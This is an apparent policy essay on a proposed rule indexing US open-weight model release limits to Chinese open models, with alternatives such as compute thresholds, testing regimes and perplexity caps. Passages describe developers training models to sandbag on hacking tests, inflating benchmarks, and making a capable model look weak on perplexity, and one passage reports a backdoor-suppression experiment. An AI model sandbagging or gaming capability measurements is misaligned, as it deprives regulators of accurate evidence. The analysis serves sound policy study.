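### Publishing more

With no margin, China would gain little technology by raising the American limit, because American companies could publish only models that score no higher than one a Chinese company has already published. With a margin of +5, Chinese developers could download American weights that score up to 5 points higher than their own, which would be worth having.

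Chinese AI companies have plenty of other reasons to publish their models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige and the chance to undercut the revenue of American closed companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads outside developers to improve the models, and the improvements attract more users. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang reported that one of the company's product directors later said a Chinese company had to publish weights to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API" (its hosted service). Publishing also suits companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own computers.

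American restrictions can prompt a release too. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 within days of the June order against Anthropic, and Lawfare considered the timing deliberate.

### Holding back

The limit follows the best open model from any Chinese company, so a single company can raise it but cannot hold it down. If Moonshot withheld a model that scores 165 to keep American companies at 155, DeepSeek could publish one that scores 163 and take the customers. Only the Chinese government could make every company hold back.

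Chinese companies could hurt American open developers by freezing their own open releases, but they lead that market and would lose the most from leaving it. A short delay would do them less harm. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 155 and Chinese companies have one in reserve that scores 160. An American company waits for permission to publish a model that scores 155, and the Chinese model at 160 comes out the same day as the American one. The American model is therefore never the best available. But testing delays would already keep American open models behind, so the tactic would add only a little to the advantage that Chinese companies would get from the rule anyway.

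### Tuning a model to the tests

Suppose a Chinese developer tunes a model to the benchmarks, so that it scores 156 when its true capability is 150. An American company would then be allowed to publish a model whose true capability is 156, and Chinese developers could download it and build on it. Inflating scores is the only one of these manipulations that would reliably give China better technology than it had. It could happen without any intent to manipulate the limit, because every developer wants high scores to advertise.

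In hacking, developers can benefit from a low score because it makes a model look safer to foreign customers and to officials in both countries. A developer could train a model to do badly on tasks that look like hacking tests, and users could restore the ability after release with some more training. If the United States set a separate limit for hacking based on the low score, American companies would have to stay below a level that criminals had already passed.

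### Will Chinese companies keep publishing?

On 17 July 2026, the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference audience in Shanghai to promote open source and called the chance to do so "rare" and "historic", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that the second of Xi's four points was about security and control, and that his wording on open source goes back to a 2017 plan, which predates modern language models. Webster concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

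Chinese officials already seemed cautious. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compared the idea with the American controls on Anthropic's models, which also came from fear of hacking.

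Chinese legal scholars were already proposing tiers before the summer. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers should only have to register basic open technology, that frontier technology should face export controls and a security assessment, and that companies should generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Cheung and Wang reported that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining this logic to the public.

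On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and most AI technology could still be exported freely, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Xinhua reported that companies publishing controlled technology as open source would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models, but these terms are milder than that suggests.

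Releases also continued. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for publishing models and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). A CCTV-linked account announced this and said companies could continue their commercial plans "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model at hacking, could also be downloaded that week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

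On this evidence, Beijing is not yet holding back its strongest models. But it now has a registration step where officials could stop a release, and they could slow the automatic licences without passing a new law.

Hacking is the most likely reason for them to do so. The draft bans exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts exports of technology for finding software flaws. If officials applied the ban to general models that can write attack code, the American hacking limit would stop rising even if Chinese companies kept publishing models that improved at everything else. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead Beijing to impose controls. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the government already watches its domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware.

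Companies may also stop publishing for their own reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service. Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted more revenue from hosted access. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* relays a prediction that Chinese developers will not be able to afford to train expensive models and give them away. The draft controls don't cover access through websites, apps and hosted services, so a company that stopped publishing could keep selling its best model abroad without raising the American limit.

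### If the reference model stops moving

Suppose Chinese labs stop publishing models when the best Chinese open model scores 162 and the best American model scores 174. If the best American score then rises by 14 points a year, it reaches 188 after one year and 202 after two.

Under a ceiling, American companies still could not publish anything above 162, so their open models would be 40 points behind the frontier after two years. This is the rule's intended safety effect, since criminals could not yet download anything stronger. But it would also disadvantage American open developers and everyone who wants to study or adapt a newer model.

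In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) argued in July that if Beijing restricted its models, the United States should spread its own as widely as possible, so that the rest of the world came to depend on them. The cap would forbid this just when American open models had the least competition, which would be a strange result for a government that adopted it to compete with China. Officials would face great pressure to raise the margin or abandon the rule.

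Under an exemption, American companies could still publish models that score above 162 if they passed the ordinary review. At first, only a few developers would need a review. Two years later, a small company 30 points behind the frontier would be training models that score 172, and it would need one too. Eventually, the agency would need enough staff to review nearly every new model.

A freeze also loses its safety benefit once a company in a third country publishes something stronger, but a limit tied only to Chinese releases would not change in response.

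The limit would give no warning of China's most dangerous models in any case. In a July statement, Anthropic suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security services. The limit should exclude secret models, because they don't change what criminals can download. But officials should not take an unchanged limit as a sign that Chinese progress has stopped.

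### When the rival's model is a copy

A Chinese developer can use distillation to copy some of an American model's abilities. It sends the American model a large number of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. This takes far less computing power than working out from scratch how to produce answers of that quality. Under a rival-indexed limit, copying creates a loop:

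1. An American company sells hosted access to a closed model that scores 174.
2. A Chinese company trains on its answers and gets a model that scores 165.
3. The Chinese company publishes the weights.
4. American officials test the copy and raise the limit to 165.
5. Other American companies publish models that score 165.

Counting only Chinese releases was meant to stop American developers from raising their own limit, but in this case a Chinese copy of an American closed model has raised it. The more the Chinese model relies on copying, the more the rule resembles a limit set a fixed distance behind the American frontier. Something similar would have happened with computers in 1998, when China's best machines relied on American technology.

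The company that built the original model loses to both the copy and the American open models that the copy made legal, while American open developers gain. A company that sold a closed model and also wanted to publish an open one would have a reason to guard less carefully against copying.

Officials could refuse to count copied models, but they would then have to prove how a foreign company trained its model. Even if they succeeded, anyone could still download the copy, so restricting an equivalent domestic model would be as futile as if the foreign one were original. To exclude copies, a government would need a different justification, such as not wanting to reward copying.

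The loop can also run without any closed model. If an American company publishes the weights of a model that scores 155, a Chinese company can train it further and publish a version that scores 158. American companies are then allowed to publish models that score 158.

### How much does copying explain?

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly Chinese ones, of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale. In a July statement, Anthropic opposed a ban on open-weight models but called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. It argued that China cannot catch up with the United States through distillation but can come "within a few months" of it.

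The technology companies that signed July's open letter objected to treating distillation as theft and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* adds that every major laboratory uses distillation. Anthropic agreed with the letter about targeted measures, so the two sides disagree less about the remedy than about how serious the problem is.

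Others give more credit to Chinese engineering. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told Congress in April that Chinese companies had turned to more efficient methods because they had fewer chips and less money than their American competitors. For example, many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each fragment of text and so needs less computing. Kotasthane and colleagues list both distillation and efficient design as reasons Chinese models are cheap to train.

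Both explanations are probably partly right, and the evidence doesn't distinguish well between them. In late November, Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reported that chip controls and defences against distillation could push GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 into 2027, and that Moonshot thought the time between its major releases might double. If the delays happen, they will suggest that American restrictions work, but not whether chip controls or distillation defences did more.

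Ending Chinese copying of American models could lower the limit considerably. If the Chinese lag is 7 months with copying and would be 14 months without it, then at 14 points a year, the limit would fall by about 8 points relative to the American frontier. A policy that ended the copying to protect American companies would therefore also tighten the limit on what American open developers could release.

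### Two countries indexed to each other

So far only the United States has had a limit. Now suppose that China adopts one as well. Let A be the score of the best American open model, C the score of the best Chinese one, and m the margin each country allows. Then

American limit = C + m

Chinese limit = A + m

Each country starts with an open model that scores 150 and has stronger, unpublished ones. They take turns, and each publishes the strongest model its limit allows.

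| Turn | Limit with m = +5 | Limit with m = 0 | Limit with m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 155 | 150 | 145 |
| China | 160 | 150 | 145 |
| United States | 165 | 150 | 145 |
| China | 170 | 150 | 145 |

If the margin is positive, both limits climb until one country runs out of stronger models to release. Each government can truthfully say it stayed within 5 points of what the other had published. If testing takes five months each turn, the best open model improves by 12 points a year, nearly as fast as the frontier.

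With no margin, both countries stall at 150, although each may have far better models in private. If they start at different levels, say 150 and 140, the weaker country can catch up to 150 and then both stop. With a margin of −5, both countries can still publish new open models, but only ones weaker than what is already in circulation.

If the two margins differ, their sum determines whether the level rises or falls. Suppose the United States chooses −5 and China chooses +7. China publishes at 157, which lets the United States publish at 152, which lets China publish at 159. The level rises by 2 points each round. A cautious margin on one side therefore slows the climb but doesn't prevent it if the other side's margin more than offsets it.

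Test errors have the same effect as a small positive margin. Suppose both countries are stuck at 150 with no margin, and an American model whose true level is 152 scores 149, so its developer publishes it. When Chinese testers later score it correctly, the Chinese limit rises to 152, and the American limit follows once a Chinese company publishes at that level. If a weak model instead scores too high and officials block it, the error delays one developer but doesn't change the limit. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so only the errors that let a model through accumulate.

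Neither country has adopted such a rule, but parts of one have appeared on the Chinese side. Z.ai and Concordia AI suggest lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the export list promptly once they were no longer advanced. If officials judge what is advanced by comparison with American models, each American release could free some Chinese technology for export. Under a cap like the July one, the resulting Chinese releases would then raise the American limit.

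A stall would be an unofficial freeze on stronger open models. Some people would welcome that, but it would be fragile. A company in a third country could make the freeze useless by releasing a single stronger model, and either government could restart the rise in capabilities by slightly widening its margin.

### Ten small steps

Small additions to risk can pass one review after another and still produce a large total. Suppose open models cause $10 million of harm a year, and each new release adds 5 per cent to whatever the harm was before. After ten releases, the harm is

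$10 million × 1.05^10 ≈ $16.3 million

which is an increase of 63 per cent. After twenty releases it is more than two and a half times the original figure.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the threshold. Suppose officials block any release that exceeds the baseline by more than 10 per cent, and each new model adds 5 per cent to the one before it. If the baseline is the previous model, they will never block a release, because each increase is only 5 per cent. If the baseline is the situation before the first release, they will allow the first model and block the second, which brings the total increase to 10.25 per cent.

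The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but defenders also improve. If they cut the harm by 5 per cent between releases, it stays roughly level. A fixed baseline has its own weakness, because it could block a developer in 2028 over risks that earlier releases had already created and that the developer's model barely affects.

A cap with no margin does not prevent this build-up, because models with equal scores can still add harm. Ten releases could together add 63 per cent without any of them exceeding the limit.

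### Gaming at home

American companies would have as much reason as Chinese ones to influence the limit, and they would be closer to the officials who set it. An open developer would want the limit based on the strongest plausible Chinese model and the tests on which that model does best. A closed developer that competes with free models would want the opposite. Both would have had reason to argue over GLM-5.3, because its rank against Western models depended on the test.

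The companies would probably also supply much of the evidence. In February 2026 the Commerce Department asked businesses for information about products available from other countries, to help it decide whether to change export rules, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Business Input on Export List Reviews and Data* (2026). Businesses often know foreign products better than officials do, but they volunteer the facts that help them. Because both sides would be well funded, officials would at least hear from each. The limit on satellite images of Israel had the opposite problem, because for two decades almost no company thought it was worth arguing about.

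A company could also try to get round the limit through a foreign affiliate. For example, an American company could send the weights of a model above the limit to its subsidiary in Singapore, which would then publish them. A limit that covered only publication in the United States would not prevent this. The government could close the gap by extending the limit to foreign subsidiaries, or by requiring a licence to send unpublished weights abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required such a licence for the largest closed models, but the government withdrew the rule.

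There was also a simpler way to avoid that rule, which controlled some foreign models trained on American chips unless the developer published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that developers in countries facing restrictions might publish their weights as an "escape hatch". *The Open Weight Paradox* considers the rule largely symbolic because of exemptions like this one. A rule that treats published weights more favourably than private ones can lead companies to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed.

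American companies could use affiliates to raise the limit as well as to avoid it. A company could pay for a Chinese laboratory's training run, wait for the laboratory to publish the result, and then publish its own model at the same level. To prevent this, officials would have to define a rival developer by ownership, headquarters, place of training or source of funds. Each definition has awkward cases, such as a company founded in Beijing by Chinese engineers, financed by American investors and later moved to Singapore. If officials count it as Chinese, its American investors can help raise the American limit, but if they don't, they may be leaving out one of the strongest models that anyone can download.

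## How could such a rule be designed, and what are the alternatives?

Many of the problems described so far are worst in the simplest version of the rule, a ceiling set at the best Chinese open model's overall score. A government could add safeguards, but most require time, money or staff, and some conflict with each other.

### Exemption or ceiling

An exemption works better than a ceiling if Chinese companies stop publishing, and it also limits the damage from measurement errors. If testers wrongly score a model above the limit, the model goes to review instead of staying unpublished, as it would under a ceiling.

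The August framework leaves out open weights, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, so there is no existing rule to exempt them from. Officials would first have to decide which models need a review. In 2024, NTIA advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before developers make the weights widely available.

Once a government has built such a review, the only benefit of a rival-indexed exemption is having fewer models to examine. In mid-2026, when the great majority of the best open models were Chinese, the exemption would probably have covered almost every American open model. If American open developers drew ahead, the exemption would save very little work.

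### Separate limits and a margin

Separate limits for each dangerous field close the gap an overall score leaves, but they give testers more chances to be wrong. Suppose an American model is exactly as capable as the best Chinese open models in hacking, biology and chemistry, and officials allow no margin. Test error makes it equally likely to score above or below the limit in each field, so if the errors are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.5³, or one in eight. Officials would hold back the model seven times out of eight, even though it is no more capable than models anyone can already download.

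Setting the limit a margin below the reference model's score protects against the opposite mistake, allowing the release of a model that is actually stronger. If scores have a 90 per cent range of 3 points either way, as before, an American model that gets the same score as the reference has an even chance of being stronger. If it scores 5 points lower, the chance falls to about one in 40.

Using both safeguards makes the rule very strict. With a margin of −5 in all three fields, a model that is truly 8 points weaker than the reference in each, or roughly seven months behind, would still fail at least one test about a third of the time. A developer can probably tolerate this if the rule is an exemption, because failing leads to a review, but under a ceiling it could needlessly delay a release by months. A government might therefore keep the margin only for biology, where a mistake could do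 the most harm.

### Waiting for wide use

Officials could also wait to raise the limit until people are using the Chinese model. For example, they might wait 60 days after its weights are published, then check its downloads, how many companies host it and what it costs to rent. The delay would give independent testers time to find out whether its developer had tuned it to the tests. Checking usage would prevent a model that hardly anyone can run from raising the limit.

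A model can be free to download without being widely used. Under Kimi K3's licence, a hosting business with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer the model commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Large American cloud companies may decide against signing one, while a criminal host would ignore the licence.

At the recent pace of progress, a 60-day wait sets American developers back a little over 2 points. It adds no delay if officials need 60 days for testing anyway. The wait makes most sense where harm grows with the number of users, as with fraud. In biology, usage figures would not reveal a single competent group that downloads the model on the first day.

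### A fixed upper limit

Under any of these versions, a sufficiently dangerous Chinese release would still permit an equally dangerous American one. A fixed upper limit, like the red lines that Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend, would prevent this. It would also stop two countries from repeatedly raising each other's limits. If both allowed a margin of +5 and the United States added a fixed limit of 165, American releases would stop at 165 and Chinese ones at 170.

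Officials could define such a limit with a trial, which would work better than an index score because nobody knows which score corresponds to a catastrophe. They might forbid publication if people without biology training who use the model complete a set of laboratory steps much more often than people who have only a search engine. Such trials are slow and expensive, so officials would probably reserve them for the few models that came close on cheaper tests.

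Once a Chinese model passes the fixed limit, the limit has a much smaller safety benefit, and American developers lose customers by obeying it. The July open letter, which Microsoft published, also warned that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. But the limit would still prevent the release of a version that is cheaper to run, or a second model that might cause its own accidents. Officials could raise the limit when defences improve, such as when DNA suppliers screen every order.

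### The assessor

A law could require one agency to measure the models by a deadline. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that a robust testing operation at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Money may not be the main obstacle, though. The article's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. A legal duty to publish by a fixed date would have helped more than extra testers.

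Outside measurement would also address part of a criticism of OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that OpenAI had compared its model with a moving target, under its own framework and without external oversight. A limit tied to rivals' releases would still use a moving target, but the developer would no longer make the comparison itself.

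The assessor could publish its scores, its methods and its margins of error while keeping dangerous questions secret, and a panel with security clearances could check the rest. Just Security also suggests standing joint assessments with allies, which Beijing would find harder to dismiss as protectionism. Conner noted in October that it is unclear whether the current American framework permits officials to share models with foreign governments.

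An appeals process should account for two kinds of mistake. If officials block a model they should have approved, the developer has every reason to appeal and can still publish if it wins. If they approve a model they should have blocked, the developer will not complain, and an appeal after publication is useless. A rule could require two weeks between approval and release, so that other agencies and outside experts can object while the weights are still private.

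### Expiry

A deadline for officials needs a consequence if they miss it. Under the 1988 export law, the government lost its power to require a licence. For model weights, that penalty could lead an understaffed agency to allow the release of a dangerous model by accident. A milder default might work better. If officials have not tested a new Chinese model within 30 days, the limit could rise automatically to 10 points below the model's score on public tests. Open models seem about four months more advanced on public tests than on private ones, and the deduction would more than cover that difference.

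The whole rule could also lapse after, say, two years unless the government renewed it, much as the National Academies' experts proposed in 1991 for controls on computers. Officials would then have to ask whether the best open models were still Chinese and whether the comparisons had worked. But developers would find it harder to plan, and a deadlock in Congress could end the rule without anyone having decided to end it. The fixed upper limit would be poorly suited to automatic expiry because its purpose does not depend on what China publishes.

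### One model under three rules

Suppose an American company has finished an open model called Heron. Its scores, and those of the best Chinese open models, are invented.

| | Overall | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight score | 160 | 150 | 155 |
| Heron | 158 | 140 | 162 |
| Fixed upper limit, if there is one | None | 170 | 160 |

Heron scores below the Chinese models overall and in hacking, but above them in biology. The next table shows what happens to it under three rules without a margin: a plain ceiling on the overall score, an exemption with tests by field, and the same exemption under a fixed upper limit.

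| Situation | Plain ceiling | Exemption with tests by field | Exemption under a fixed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron as finished | May publish | Needs a review of its biology | May not publish |
| Heron as finished, after a Chinese release that scores 164 in biology | May publish | May publish | May not publish |
| Heron retrained to score 140 in biology and 161 overall, with no new Chinese release | May not publish | May publish | May publish |

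In the first case, the plain ceiling permits the version with the strongest biology of any open model. In the last, the company has removed the dangerous material and made up for it with better mathematics, but the ceiling forbids this safer version because its overall score is one point too high. This is a strong reason to test each field separately.

The two exemptions differ most in the middle case. Anyone can now download a Chinese model that is more dangerous than Heron in biology, so the exemption with tests by field would allow the release of Heron's weights, while the fixed limit would still keep them private. Keeping them private would be worth the lost sales if Heron were much cheaper to run than the Chinese model, but hardly so if both needed the same expensive hardware.

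### Alternatives that ignore the rival

Several other proposals would restrict or encourage open releases without waiting to see what China does. The table applies them to Heron as finished.

| Alternative | What happens to Heron | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold with disclosure duties | The company discloses its safety measures, then may publish | Training compute is a rough guide to danger, and disclosure stops nothing |
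| Testing every capable model | Tests decide, probably on biology | A model that fails may already have a Chinese equivalent |
| Controls on chips and hosting | The company may publish, but officials can restrict hosts | Copies on private machines and foreign hosts escape |
| Scheduled open releases | The company publishes on a planned date if Heron passes an independent evaluation | Only companies that accept the bargain take part |
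| Small open versions | The company may keep Heron closed but must publish a small model distilled from it | Small models are the easiest for criminals to run |
| Perplexity limit | It depends on how well Heron's base model predicts text | Later training can add a great deal of ability |

### Compute thresholds and disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law prohibits companies from publishing the weights of models above a set capability level.

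A developer can tell before training starts whether it will cross a compute threshold, which it can't do with a limit that depends on a Chinese company's next release. Foreign developers can't manipulate the threshold either. But compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and Epoch AI points out that this is especially true when developers train a model to reason.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries assumed stronger models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. The warning was right about 2025, but pretraining has been improving quickly again since early 2026, at least at OpenAI. A law that counted only one kind of training would therefore have failed to match how models were improving at one time or another.

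Disclosure also protects less against the misuse of open models than of closed ones, because a company can report misuse of published weights but cannot block it.

### Testing every capable model

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every sufficiently capable model be tested for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before it could enter the American market. Officials could later remove a model if continued testing found a new flaw. China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a government assessment before offering a model to the public there, although the assessment mainly concerns political content.

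Proposals differ on who should run the tests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI manage a network of vetted auditors. Third Way, an American think tank, wants the federal review to be mandatory and tiered.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues against compulsory tests for open models because users start modifying a model as soon as it appears, so a test of the original could be obsolete within days while still giving people false confidence. It adds that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot absorb months of legal work. The worry about small developers is fair, and exempting weaker models would address much of it. The worry about modified models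 applies equally to a rival-indexed limit, which also depends on testing the original. It is more a reason to test versions that someone has tried to make dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, than to skip testing.

Tests could determine how widely a model is released, not just whether it is released. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed widening access in stages, from a monitored hosted service to full publication, and moving on only when the evidence supports it, according to SmarterX. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers of openness. While a model is hosted, the company could see how people try to misuse it and still be able to stop them. But it could not see what they would be able to do after retraining the model, because retraining becomes possible only with full publication.

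### Controls on chips and hosting

A government can restrict the computers that run models instead of restricting the weights. For Chinese models, Just Security suggests using a Commerce Department programme that can bar American firms from using risky foreign technology, and it cites two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of one Russian company, the antivirus maker Kaspersky. In January 2025 it banned a category of products, internet-connected car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Officials could similarly forbid American companies from hosting either one developer's models or any Chinese model that fails certain tests.

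Hosts currently do little to check the models they offer. Microsoft once said that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before offering it, but it now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including the open Chinese ones. Requiring hosts to test models would therefore add a safeguard that is largely missing.

These controls could make an already published model harder to use, which no limit on new American releases can do. They work best for models as large as K3, though a customer refused by a host in the United States can try one abroad. Restricting chips makes the next Chinese model harder to build but doesn't affect models already in circulation.

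### Scheduled releases

American AI companies want to cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models, without being sued for collusion. In October, the Manhattan Institute proposed giving them a safe harbour from antitrust law for this cooperation. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

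The proposal responds to Chinese competition, but it would not tie release limits to Chinese releases. Its argument is that developers build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. Under a schedule, customers would know roughly when to expect a company's next model, and competition among the companies hosting it would keep the price close to the cost of computing.

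The bargain depends on how much companies value the antitrust protection. Those that sell closed models keep even their older ones private, partly because they fear distillation, and some may prefer to keep doing so. A published timetable would also put pressure on the evaluators. If customers expected Heron in March and its biology results were worrying in February, the evaluators would have to disappoint everyone waiting for it, so the timetable would need to allow for a missed release.

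### Small open versions

A company could also keep its best model closed and publish a much smaller version. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish an "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters as the original and would learn from the same data and from the original's answers. Researchers could look inside it and test safety methods on it before applying them to the original.

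The proposal is cheap. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, mostly for training. That is the minimum size for an original with 1.6 trillion parameters. A model the size of K3 would need an analog with at least 14 billion, which would presumably cost more, though still very little by the industry's standards.

The evidence that safety methods carry over from smaller models to larger ones is encouraging, but it covers much smaller jumps in size than analogs would require. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion parameters and found an adjustment to its internal activity that suppressed the bad behaviour. They translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and it cut the rate at which the trigger worked from about 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. In another experiment,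 adjustments from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in a model with 8 billion. The largest of these jumps is eightfold, whereas an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that an analog would be too weak to help much with misuse, but they also cite work in which compression loses less than 2 per cent of a large model's capability. If distillation preserves that much, Heron's analog might contain nearly as much dangerous biological knowledge as Heron and run on far cheaper hardware. Their proposal would require a security evaluation before release, and Heron's analog would need a strict one.

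### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on how far the most capable systems may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

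OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested in November that companies commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

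This limit would apply to both closed and open models, and it would address loss of human control, a danger that a limit tied to Chinese releases leaves out. However, no point on the perplexity scale is known to correspond to human ability, so somebody would have to decide which perplexity indicates a model that people can no longer supervise.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives an example from the exchange in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the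 same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic also argued that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He added that scores are hard to compare across companies because each divides text into tokens differently and uses different data.

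The floor might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open score (range 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a fixed floor would cut progress from 14 points a year to about 7.

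Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it looks incapable. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard could improve over time.

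A government could adopt a perplexity limit for the most capable models, but it would still need a separate rule for open releases. If Heron's base model stayed above the perplexity floor, the company could finish training it, and the measurement would not reveal its unusual skill in biology. The limit also would not determine whether Heron's weights should be published.
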